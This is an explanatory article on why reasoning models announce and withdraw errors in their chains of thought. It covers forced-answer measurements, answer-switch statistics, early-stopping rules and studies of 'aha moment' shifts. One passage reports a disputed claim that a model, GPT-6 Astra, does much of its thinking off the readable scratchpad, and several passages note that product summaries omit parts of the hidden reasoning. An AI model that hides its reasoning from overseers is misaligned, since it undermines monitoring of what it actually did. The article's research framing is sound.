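# Reasoning models that reverse themselves: announced errors, withdrawn corrections and final answers

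## What does a reader see when a reasoning model changes its mind?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In it, the model might restate a proof, a bug or a sum, try an approach and check the result. The final answer, which is the response meant for the user, comes after the trace. OpenAI's o1 brought the design to wide attention in 2024, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek now all work this way.

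Reasoning traces often contain reversals, in which a model reaches a result, writes that it has made a serious mistake, gives a different result, and a few sentences later withdraws the claim that it made a mistake. The meaning of a reversal depends on how the model produces the text and on whether the text matches the answer the model would have given at that point.

### How the text comes about

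A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that written working helps because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and takes it back in as input.

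A reasoning model cannot erase what it has written. It can only correct an error by adding some version of "wait, that's wrong", and the error stays in the input for everything that follows. In a raw trace from GPT-5.2 that OpenAI published, the model uses a word it was supposed to avoid and then writes, "I can't delete earlier text?"

Reasoning models pick up the habit of announcing a change of mind during training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, in this way. The score depended on the accuracy and format of the answer and not on the steps in between, so a trace that went straight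 to the right answer earned the same reward as one that got there after a false alarm. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's responses grew longer and more accurate during this training, and that the model began to reconsider its own earlier text, which the company called an "aha moment".

R1's training was more complicated. DeepSeek first trained it on collected traces, some of which human annotators had corrected, and then on roughly 600,000 filtered reasoning examples. In the last phase, a learned reward model also scored answers to general prompts, which no simple rule can check. Marjanović and colleagues therefore caution that R1's human-sounding habits may owe much to how its training data was selected. When R1 writes "hmm" or "hold on", it may just be reproducing a style that its developers kept in the data.

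The output also needs a marker between the trace and the answer. R1-Zero was instructed to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. DeepSeek still uses thinking tags in its V4 models of 2026, and serving software such as LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser* splits the output at the closing tag. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, instead use a channel named "analysis" for the trace and one named "final" for the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the trace and the answer are both ordinary text, and that the model has merely learned where to put its scratch work. He has seen older models, with thinking switched off, write their reasoning into a command-line tool instead of the trace.

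Some reasoning is not separated from the answer by a marker. A model without a thinking mode will reason step by step inside its answer if the user asks it to, so any reversal appears there. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's developer guide for the GPT-5.5 generation, those models can also write visible text before and between periods of hidden thinking. OpenAI recommends labelling this text as commentary, because otherwise software may treat an interim remark as the final answer.

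### A worked example: 17 × 24

The following trace is constructed. No model produced it.

> 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 17 × 24 = 408. Wait, I've made a major mistake. 340 + 68 is 398, so the answer is 398. Hmm, no. 40 + 68 is 108, and 300 + 108 is 408. My first result was right. The answer is 408.

The second sentence is an error announcement, a statement in the model's own text that it has made a mistake. Here the announcement is false, and the model withdraws it. Small changes to this example give four different outcomes.

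| Outcome | First result | After the announcement | Trace ends on | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real correction | 398 | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Withdrawn error announcement | 408 | 398 | 408 | 408 |
| Answer loss | 408 | 398 | 398 | 398 |
| Trace-answer mismatch | 408 | 398 | 408 | 398 |

In a real correction, the announcement is true and the change is an improvement. A withdrawn error announcement takes some time and leaves the answer unchanged. In an answer loss, the model would have answered correctly at some point but ends with a wrong answer. In a trace-answer mismatch, the trace concludes one thing and the final answer states another. These categories overlap. The mismatch in the table also contains a withdrawn announcement, and it counts as an answer loss because the model would have answered 408 at some point. A mismatch can also end with the correct answer, as when the trace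 ends on 398 and the final answer is 408.

Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell the first two rows apart, or the last two.

Even the full trace doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had stopped earlier. The constructed text briefly declares 398, but the model might have answered differently if its thinking had ended there. Researchers test this with forced answer completion. They cut the trace at a chosen point, insert the marker that ends the thinking, and let the model answer at once. (Ronacher describes a program for running DeepSeek models that turns thinking off in the same way, by supplying the closing tag before the model has written anything.) Repeating the cut after every step gives researchers a record of forced answers to compare with the written trace.

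For the 17 × 24 trace, the second record could show at least two patterns, even though the visible text is the same. The forced answer might be 408 at every cut, including the one directly after "the answer is 398", in which case the reversal happened only in the text. Or the forced answers might run 408, 398, 408, in which case the model's answer changed twice, and a cut between the two changes would have produced a wrong response. The forced answer can also change from one step to the next, which is called an answer switch, without a "wait" anywhere in the text.

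Interrupting a model to force an answer has limits. The model might never have stopped at that point if left to continue. Models also usually sample tokens with some randomness, so forcing an answer at the same point can give different results on different tries. Still, a forced answer is a far better guide to the model's current answer than the tone of its prose. The method requires the raw trace and control over how the text continues, so most outsiders need open-weight models to use it.

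### What the main products show

Most users of the best-known models never see a raw trace. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists no display setting that returns one for its current Claude models. Developers can request a summary written by a different model or receive an empty block, which is the default on newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A request to repeat the reasoning in the answer may be refused. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models replaced that with a summary.

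OpenAI likewise keeps the raw reasoning of its commercial models out of its API and provides a summary only on request. Google offers "thought summaries" for Gemini, also only if the developer turns them on. All three companies charge for the full hidden text, regardless of how much of it the customer can read. By contrast, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's API returns the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer. OpenAI also provides the full chain of thought for gpt-oss.

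These terms apply to developers, and an app may display less than its developer receives. In early 2025 OpenAI made the reasoning display in ChatGPT more detailed for its o3-mini model. According to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency*, users still found that it read like a summary, and OpenAI acknowledged this.

Readers can easily mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for the reasoning itself. In OpenAI's own sample, the summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" runs to about seventy words in the first person, about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. The answer is one sentence. Nothing in the summary's style shows that a summarizer wrote it.

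*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summaries, and that one summary covered only closing remarks about formatting and none of the mathematics. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the thinking, but a summary could do that and still omit a reversal. A fair summary of the constructed trace would be "I split 24 into 20 and 4, added the two products and checked the sum: 408." It leaves out the false alarm, which contributed nothing to the result. A summary with no reversals is therefore poor evidence that the trace had none. A "wait" in a summary isn't firm evidence of a reversal either, since the wording is the summarizer's.

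A model can reason without the reader seeing any summary of it. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an OpenAI reply confirmed that the older o3 model could leave out the summary even when a developer asked for it, particularly if the request included tools. In the Japanese edition of its guide, *Gemini の思考*, Google warns developers to be ready for thinking blocks with an empty summary or none.

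A raw trace may also be incomplete. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) relayed a report that GPT-6 Astra can do more of its thinking "off the scratchpad", in internal computation that leaves no text. The extent of this is disputed. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the claim that Astra hides its trace as a rumour, and asks whether the model's reported design, which runs the same layers repeatedly, is related to hiding a trace at all.

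### The shape of a long trace

The 17 × 24 example is three lines long, but real traces can run to thousands of words. DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read in full. Marjanović and colleagues (journal version, January 2026) went through R1's traces by hand to find recurring parts. They then had GPT-4o label those parts in 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected its labels.

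A typical R1 trace opens with a problem definition, in which the model restates the task and what it has to find. In the next stage, which the study calls the bloom cycle, the model breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. This stage is usually the longest. The model then goes through anywhere from zero to dozens of reconstruction cycles, which tend to start with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and in which it reconsiders something from the bloom cycle. The trace ends with a short final decision, often with a phrase like "I think I'm confident now". The problem definition and the final decision each stay about the same length from task to task, and most of the difference in trace length comes from the reconstruction cycles.

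So the interim answer arrives early, and much of what a reader scrolls through afterwards is re-checking. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination, after a cow chewing its cud. In one of the study's examples, a primary-school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 has to find the total. It gets 3 in its first pass. It then writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" and gets 3 again. Next it runs two nearly identical checks on whether "half that much" might refer to something else, and gets 3 both times.

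On harder problems, reversals have more at stake. Asked how many ways 8 people can sit at a round table if 3 of them insist on sitting together, R1 treats the three as a block and correctly finds 720. In the second cycle, it fixes one of the three, Pierre, in place, puts the other two on either side of him, and gets 240. That counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the trio, a third of the total. The trace then includes a note that the two figures conflict and a question about which is correct. In cycle 13, R1 gets 240 again, and the question reappears. It starts on a new formula in cycle 18 but drops it, and by cycle 20 it has a third figure, 480. The trace now contains three candidate answers, the first of which is correct, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which one the model would have given if someone had stopped it there.

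The reconstruction cycles in that trace are of unequal worth. Long ones usually develop a new approach to the end, and the study calls these re-blooms. They cluster early and return now and then later on. Short cycles mostly go back over an approach the model has already examined, or abandon a new one before it leads anywhere. To put a number on the repetition, Marjanović and colleagues measured how many five-word runs in a trace recur, and how varied its vocabulary is:

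$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the trace and $p(w)$ is the share of those words that are $w$. The value is 1 if no word repeats, and it falls as words repeat. As mathematics problems got harder, verbatim repetition rose and variety fell. Across the four kinds of task, however, traces that spent a long time in reconstruction did not necessarily contain much rumination, so length alone is a bad measure of rumination.

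R1 attaches statements of confidence to its results throughout, but Marjanović and colleagues advise against using them to gauge its progress. R1 keeps re-opening points right after checking them and expressing confidence in them, which a model that monitored its own progress effectively would not do.

All this describes one model from January 2025. The same team also looked at two later open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned in much the same way, but gpt-oss's pattern was very different, which shows that a model can reason without the common loops of "wait" and "alternatively".

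## How often does a model's answer change while it reasons?

A reader can count reversals in the text from the trace alone, but needs the list of forced answers to count changes in the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, compiled such lists for thousands of traces from open-weight models. Their headline result is that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its answer in only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. It almost never changed its answer when choosing a software tool, but usually did when solving a numeric problem.

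### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Datta and colleagues let the model finish, then split its reasoning trace into sentences. After the first $i$ sentences they insert the end-of-thinking marker and an answer prefix, which is the opening of an answer in the required format. For a multiple-choice question the prefix is `{"answer": "`, so the next token should be a letter from A to D. For a numeric problem the prefix opens the box that holds the result. Whatever the model writes next is the forced answer $A_i$. They do this after every sentence and once before the first, which gives $A_0$, the answer without any reasoning. A trace of $n$ sentences yields a list $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$.

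The number of answer switches is the number of neighbouring pairs in the list that differ:

$$\text{switches} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} [A_i \neq A_{i+1}]$$

The bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The index of the last switch shows where the answer stops moving:

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is −1 by convention. Everything the model writes after step $t^*+1$ is post-decision reasoning, and its length is measured in tokens.

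A transient answer flip is a departure that the model undoes within $k$ steps, with $k = 3$ as the default:

$$\text{flips} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k-1} \big[\, \exists\, \ell \in \{1,\dots,k\} : A_{i+\ell+1} = A_i \ \text{ and } \ A_{i+j} \neq A_i \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,\ell \,\big]$$

In words, the answer at step $i$ disappears for one to three steps and then comes back. To separate such flips from lasting changes, Datta and colleagues use hold-for-$k$ smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared $k$ times in a row and keeps the old one until then:

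$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \dots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here is how that works on six made-up forced answers to 17 × 24, if the smoothed list starts from the first answer:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 408 | 408 | 398 | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Smoothed, $k = 3$ | 408 | 408 | 408 | 408 | 408 | 408 |

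The answer changes from 408 at step 1 to 398 at step 2 and back to 408 at step 3. This makes two switches, the last with index 2, and one transient flip, because 408 returns after one step. Smoothing leaves no switches because 398 never appears three times in a row.

Smoothing can also erase a change that matters. If the forced answers are 398, 398, 398, 398, 408, the model has corrected itself in its last sentence and is about to answer 408, but the smoothed list stays at 398 throughout. Smoothed counts therefore miss corrections in the last two sentences of a trace.

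All these measures ignore the wording of the trace, so they are not counts of visible reasoning shifts.

### Results by task

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at medium and high reasoning effort. The multiple-choice questions had four options, and the numeric problems had answers that fit in a single token. In the search task, the model had to write a query for a search engine. Two queries counted as the same answer if their similarity in meaning, measured using a separate language model, was at least 0.9 (cosine similarity). In the tool task, the model had to pick one tool from a list. The researchers sampled 500 traces for the numeric task and 1,000 for each of the others.

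The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B and for gpt-oss-20b at high effort. In cells with two figures, the first is raw and the second is smoothed.

| Task | Model | Switches per trace | Flips per trace | Traces with no switch | Tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 | 58.6% / 67.0% | 555 / 867 |
| Multiple choice | gpt-oss-20b | 2.16 / 0.63 | 0.97 | 56.1% / 63.6% | 584 / 713 |
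| Numeric | Qwen3-4B | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 | 19.4% / 23.5% | 847 / 1,193 |
| Numeric | gpt-oss-20b | 13.02 / 2.35 | 5.82 | 9.9% / 14.6% | 824 / 1,438 |
| Search | Qwen3-4B | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 | 53.5% / 63.0% | 148 / 107 |
| Search | gpt-oss-20b | 0.55 / 0.03 | 0.29 | 74.7% / 97.3% | 37 / 63 |
| Tool choice | Qwen3-4B | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 | 97.7% / 98.8% | 647 / 856 |
| Tool choice | gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.44 | 87.3% / 96.1% | 577 / 678 |

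For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces with a lasting change ranges from about 1% on tool choice to about 77% on numeric problems. The 32% headline figure mostly reflects the mix of tasks. It also seems to come from the smoothed lists, since weighting the smoothed rates by the number of traces gives about 31%, while weighting the raw rates the same way gives 37%.

Most changes of answer are short-lived. On numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer averaged 7.15 switches per trace, but only 1.64 after smoothing. Numeric traces with any lasting change had about two each. Bigger models' answers weren't consistently more stable.

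Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference between tasks, since a random guess matches the eventual answer a quarter of the time when there are four options but hardly ever when the answer is a number. But reasoning also contributes more to accuracy on numeric problems. When Datta and colleagues cut off nearly all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and by 60 on numeric problems.

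The paper's other headline figure is that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last switch. This too matches the smoothed figures; the raw ones average about 550. Under the formula, a trace whose answer never changes counts entirely as post-decision reasoning, but the published averages appear to leave such traces out. On tool choice, 97.7% of Qwen3-4B's traces had no switch, yet the average share of tokens after the last switch was 41%. That share would be close to 100% if the traces without a switch were counted in full, and close to 0% if they were counted as zero. The average of 647 tokens in the tool row therefore seems to describe only about 23 traces out of 1,000. If so, the headline figure understates how much text the model writes after its answer stops changing.

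When gpt-oss-20b went from medium to high reasoning effort on numeric problems, the number of tokens after the last switch rose from 307 to 824, while the share of traces with no switch barely changed (8.0% to 9.9%). These counts don't show whether the text after the last switch affects the answer.

### An answer can settle early and be wrong

The same team repeated the measurements on three harder benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the 2026 AIME (a mathematics competition for school students).

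| Benchmark | Accuracy | Traces with no switch (raw) | Switches (raw / smoothed) | Share of tokens after last switch (raw / smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 10.8 / 1.3 | 49.9% / 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 10.9 / 1.5 | 45.7% / 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 14.3 / 2.1 | 16.4% / 32.9% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that early decisions persist on harder problems. The AIME row supports this only weakly, because in the raw figures the answer was still changing until about five-sixths of the way through the trace.

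On Humanity's Last Exam, the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the last in 39.2% of traces, but the model got only 5.2% of the questions right. Even if every correct answer came from one of these steady traces, at least 87% of the steady traces ended on a wrong answer.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, came to a similar finding with a different measure. Instead of forcing an answer at the cut, they let the model carry on reasoning from there, 128 times over, and looked at where it ended up. The stability of a partial trace is the share of those continuations that reach the same final answer as the original:

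$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} [\,y^{(m)} = y\,]$$

Here $y$ is the original trace's final answer, $y^{(m)}$ is the final answer of continuation $m$, and $N$ is 128. Replacing $y$ with the correct answer in the same formula gives the model's chance of getting the problem right from that point, which they call the potential.

A forced answer is the one the model gives if it has to stop now, while stability depends on the answers it reaches if it continues, so the two measures can point to different answers. If the 17 × 24 trace is cut right after "the answer is 398", the forced answer may well be 398. But if nearly every continuation finds the slip, the stability of 408 stays close to 1.

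Bachmann and colleagues found that correct answers are not always more stable than wrong ones, and that some models settle on a wrong answer very early and keep it. Their evidence is curves for individual traces, which show that such errors happen but not how common they are. They also prove that the potential, averaged over all traces that end correctly, cannot fall as the trace goes on, but single traces are much less regular. On problems from the 2024 AIME that the model sometimes failed, the potential rose steadily in only 36% of Qwen3-32B's correct traces and 15% of Qwen3-0.6B's. It dropped sharply in 18% and 41% of those traces, respectively, often where the model pursued a promising approach that failed.

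### Does the interruption itself change the answer?

Every forced answer comes from an interruption, and the interruption may produce some of the changes it appears to detect.

A model's answer may also change because of how the request is worded. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut short two open models' reasoning traces on competition mathematics and asked for the answer in two different wordings at each cut. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Their accuracy over 46,360 cuts differed by less than a percentage point. An answer forced early in a trace is therefore often a placeholder.

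Datta and colleagues used one fixed prefix per task, so a change of wording can't explain the switches they found. But if rewording the request can change the answer, adding almost any sentence might too. A fixed wording can also hide changes in the answer. In one trace that Mo and colleagues examined, a placeholder from the first cut persisted through 27 consecutive forced answers.

On multiple-choice and numeric problems, Datta and colleagues took the most probable token as the forced answer, so chance plays no part in that step. However, a shift from 51% to 49% in the probability of option C can then register as a full switch. They drew search queries at random with a sampling temperature of 0.6, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, so two draws at the same cut could differ. That may be why a quarter of gpt-oss-20b's search traces contained a raw switch and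 under 3% contained a smoothed one. The trace is also a random draw, so a second run on the same question could give a different list of answers.

The end-of-thinking marker may also fail to end the thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it partway through traces from four open models and watched for a second marker later in the answer, a sign that the model had gone on reasoning. The rate depended heavily on the model and on the rule that picked the cut:

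| Model | Second marker, cut by confidence | Second marker, cut by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

When R1-Distill-14B ended its own thinking on one of the mathematics benchmarks, it never produced a second end-of-thinking marker. When the first marker was inserted to cut the reasoning short, the rate of second markers rose to about 40% for cuts that removed more than 90% of the reasoning. The text before the second marker contained "Wait", as reasoning traces do, and was longer when more reasoning had been cut. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) also describes reasoning leaking into the answer, with some answers up to ten times their usual length after an early interruption.

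Koh and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. When they raised the weight on the inserted marker, the rate of second markers in R1-Distill-14B fell from 16.3% to 3.8%. Banning the second marker outright made the answers longer and less accurate, so the model had evidently kept reasoning without it.

This is a smaller problem for the Datta figures than it first appears. When Koh and colleagues placed an answer template directly after the marker, much as Datta and colleagues do, the rate fell from 16.3% to 1.6%. Datta and colleagues also read only the next token on multiple-choice and numeric problems, so the model has no room to reason further. That token may still be a guess if the model isn't ready to answer.

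A better check avoids interrupting the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations as it reasons. They compared the probes with forced answers, obtained by interrupting the model and prompting it to answer, on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe gave the eventual answer at least 90% confidence at every step. On GPQA-Diamond, both methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. In smaller models, forced answers lagged behind the probes. They suggest that the forcing prompt may be the cause, because the model would not have written that text itself.

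On some tasks, models show no sign of deciding on an answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test in which a model received longer and longer pieces of 100 solutions known to be correct. When it had only the earliest steps, its accuracy was about a twentieth of what it reached with the full solution, and its accuracy rose as it received more steps.

The difference between tasks holds up under these checks, since a method that never interrupts the model finds the same split between recall and multi-step problems. The share of traces with no switch also holds up, because noise tends to add switches, and the same forced answer at every cut is hard to explain as a run of placeholders. The raw switch counts are much less reliable. Thirteen switches in a numeric trace do not mean that the model reached thirteen new conclusions, and many of the early ones probably come from forcing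 the model to answer before it had an answer. The position of the last switch is also uncertain, because a single noisy answer near the end can move it by hundreds of tokens.

### Stopping once the answer has settled

If so much text comes after the last switch, stopping the model there would save money, but a program would have to identify the last switch without seeing what comes next. Datta and colleagues could locate it only because they had the whole trace.

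Agreement among several forced answers in a row, the test that hold-for-3 smoothing applies, is a poor rule for deciding when to stop a model's reasoning. On one problem in the study by Mo and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model gave 37 at ten consecutive cuts but reached the correct answer, 46, when left to run. In 736 of 1,500 traces on one benchmark, the model settled for a while on an answer that it later dropped, and 84% of those traces ended correctly.

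Requiring more matching answers before stopping makes premature stops less common but saves fewer tokens. With three matching answers, the rule cut token use by 76%, but a third of its stops were premature, meaning that the model would have abandoned the answer if it had kept reasoning. With twelve, the rule cut token use by 32%, and about one stop in nine was premature. Of those 216 premature stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a wrong answer, and 16 preserved a correct answer that it would have replaced with a wrong one. With thirty, the rule cut token use by 8%, and 7% of stops were premature. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met even the most lenient of their three standards, which required a 30% cut in token use with a loss of no more than 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

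Stopping rules that use the model's confidence do better. DEER, an existing method, prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. In the same tests, it saved 28% of tokens and lost a third of a percentage point of accuracy. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict whether the current forced answer would be the last. On multiple choice, it saved 483 tokens per query and lost 1.4 points, while stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens but lost 4.5 points. On numeric problems, the classifier saved 836 tokens and lost 2.6 points.

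Saving more tokens quickly lowers accuracy. The paper's text reports a loss of roughly 4% for saving 1,000 tokens on numeric problems with a classifier trained on all the tasks together, but its appendix lists losses of 7.7 points at 861 tokens and 19.2 points at 1,048. Boppana and colleagues report larger savings on multiple-choice questions, where their probe kept 97% of R1's accuracy while cutting 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

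Shortening a model's reasoning can also lengthen its answer. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, an agreement rule cut R1-Distill-14B's average reasoning by 45%, from 4,156 tokens to 2,284. The average answer grew from 547 tokens to 1,761, so the total fell by only 14%.

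## When a model announces a mistake, has it made one?

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero broke off partway through a mathematics problem, wrote "Wait" and went back over its working. This became the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning could teach a model to correct itself, but a single example couldn't show how often such moments happen or whether they lead to better answers. By early February, researchers at SEA AI Lab had published a pilot study whose title suggested there may be no aha moment in this kind of training.

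Researchers could test directly whether announced mistakes are real by collecting many announcements and checking each one against the text before it. They have mostly made an easier measurement, whether traces that contain a change of mind end in correct answers more often than traces that don't.

### A million traces, sorted by a judge

The largest such comparison comes from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three small open models with the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. Most of their results concern one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they tested at 20 stages of training and four sampling temperatures, with eight attempts at every problem. The problems were the 500 mathematics questions in the MATH-500 benchmark, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. That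 makes 723,200 traces for this model alone.

A trace counts as containing a reasoning shift if it has both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material revision of what came before. The revision can be a new method, a new candidate answer or the repair of a contradiction. A program first searches for the cues. GPT-4o then checks the traces that contain one for a material revision, and doubtful cases count as "no shift".

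GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test traces. Pairs of humans agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so people also have trouble telling a shift from a hesitation.

A shift differs from an error announcement. A shift can begin with "Wait, factoring would be quicker" when the model has made no mistake. If the model writes "Wait, I've made a major mistake" and then checks its work and finds nothing wrong, the passage contains a cue but perhaps no revision, and without a revision it doesn't count as a shift.

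The paper also has a stricter definition, meant to capture the aha moment itself. It applies to a problem $q$ and a stage of training $k$, and has three conditions:

$$P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1 \quad \text{for all } i < k$$

$$P_i(\text{shift} \mid q) < \delta_2 \quad \text{for all } i < k$$

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$$

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for cases where a model used to fail a problem and rarely changed course on it, but now does better in traces where it changes course than in its traces overall. Such cases almost never happened. In mathematics, the thresholds they selected flagged at most 0.57% of the pairs of problem and training stage, and even there they found no reliable gain in accuracy.

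### The headline figure is mostly about sliding blocks

Pooled over all three kinds of problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of the traces with a shift and in 16.44% of those without. Taken at face value, a change of mind is a terrible sign. But the results by domain look quite different:

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
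| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The small model solved only about 75 Rush Hour boards in 320,000 attempts, with or without a shift. It also shifted far more often on Rush Hour than on any other task, so Rush Hour accounts for 83% of all its traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one.

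About four-fifths of the headline difference comes from pooling the domains, because so many of the traces with a shift are Rush Hour traces. Even if shifts made no difference within any domain, the pooled accuracy of traces with a shift would be about 5.2%, far below 16.4%. With Rush Hour left out, the comparison is 15% against 28%.

In crosswords the pattern was reversed, and traces with a shift were right twice as often as traces without one. This is weak evidence that reconsidering helps, because only about a thousand crossword traces had a shift. The advantage was largest at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and its eight attempts at a clue are nearly identical. The roughly 200 traces with a shift at that setting may therefore represent only a few dozen separate cases. At the highest temperature, traces with a shift did 4.5 points worse.

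So the finding worth keeping is the one in mathematics, where every model in the table did worse in traces with a shift.

### Hard problems produce both shifts and errors

A model rarely needs to write "wait" on an easy problem. On a hard one, it gets stuck, tries something else and often still fails. Traces with a shift would then be less accurate even if every shift were an improvement, just as people who saw a doctor this week are less healthy on average than people who didn't.

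To deal with this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted regressions with problem fixed effects. The regression gives every problem its own baseline, so that it compares attempts at one problem with other attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, most of the gap disappeared:

| Model | Raw gap | Gap with problem fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
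| Llama 3.1-8B | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the second averages over all problems, including those that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The size of the remaining gap is also uncertain. In separate regressions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was about 6 points at the highest temperature and 1 point or less at the other three, though the sign was negative at all four.

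In crosswords, the fixed effects reduced the advantage from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is within the range of chance.

A second difficulty remains even with fixed effects, because some of the eight attempts at the same problem go wrong early and others don't. Suppose the model writes "wait" and changes course only in the attempts that went wrong, and this rescues one in seven of them. Traces with a shift will then be right 14% of the time. That is much worse than the attempts that never went wrong, but it may be much better than the same attempts would have done without the shift. Measuring the shift's effect requires comparing how the same half-finished trace ends with and without it, which a regression on completed traces doesn't do.

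The paper's description of shifts as "generally harmful to accuracy" is therefore too strong. Its other description of them, as symptoms of unstable inference, fits the evidence better. When a mathematics trace contains a shift, the answer is more likely to be wrong, whether or not the shift caused the error.

The same holds when the model is unsure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than those without, although shifts might be expected to help most there if they were a response to doubt. Among the rest, the gap was 22.9 points. Shifts also did not become helpful as training went on.

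### Do the results carry over to bigger models?

Most of this evidence comes from a model small enough to run on a phone, after brief training that raised its mathematics score from 31% to 35%. The prompts also invited the model to reconsider. The crossword prompt gave it a sentence beginning "Wait" to use when a check failed, so those shifts were hardly spontaneous.

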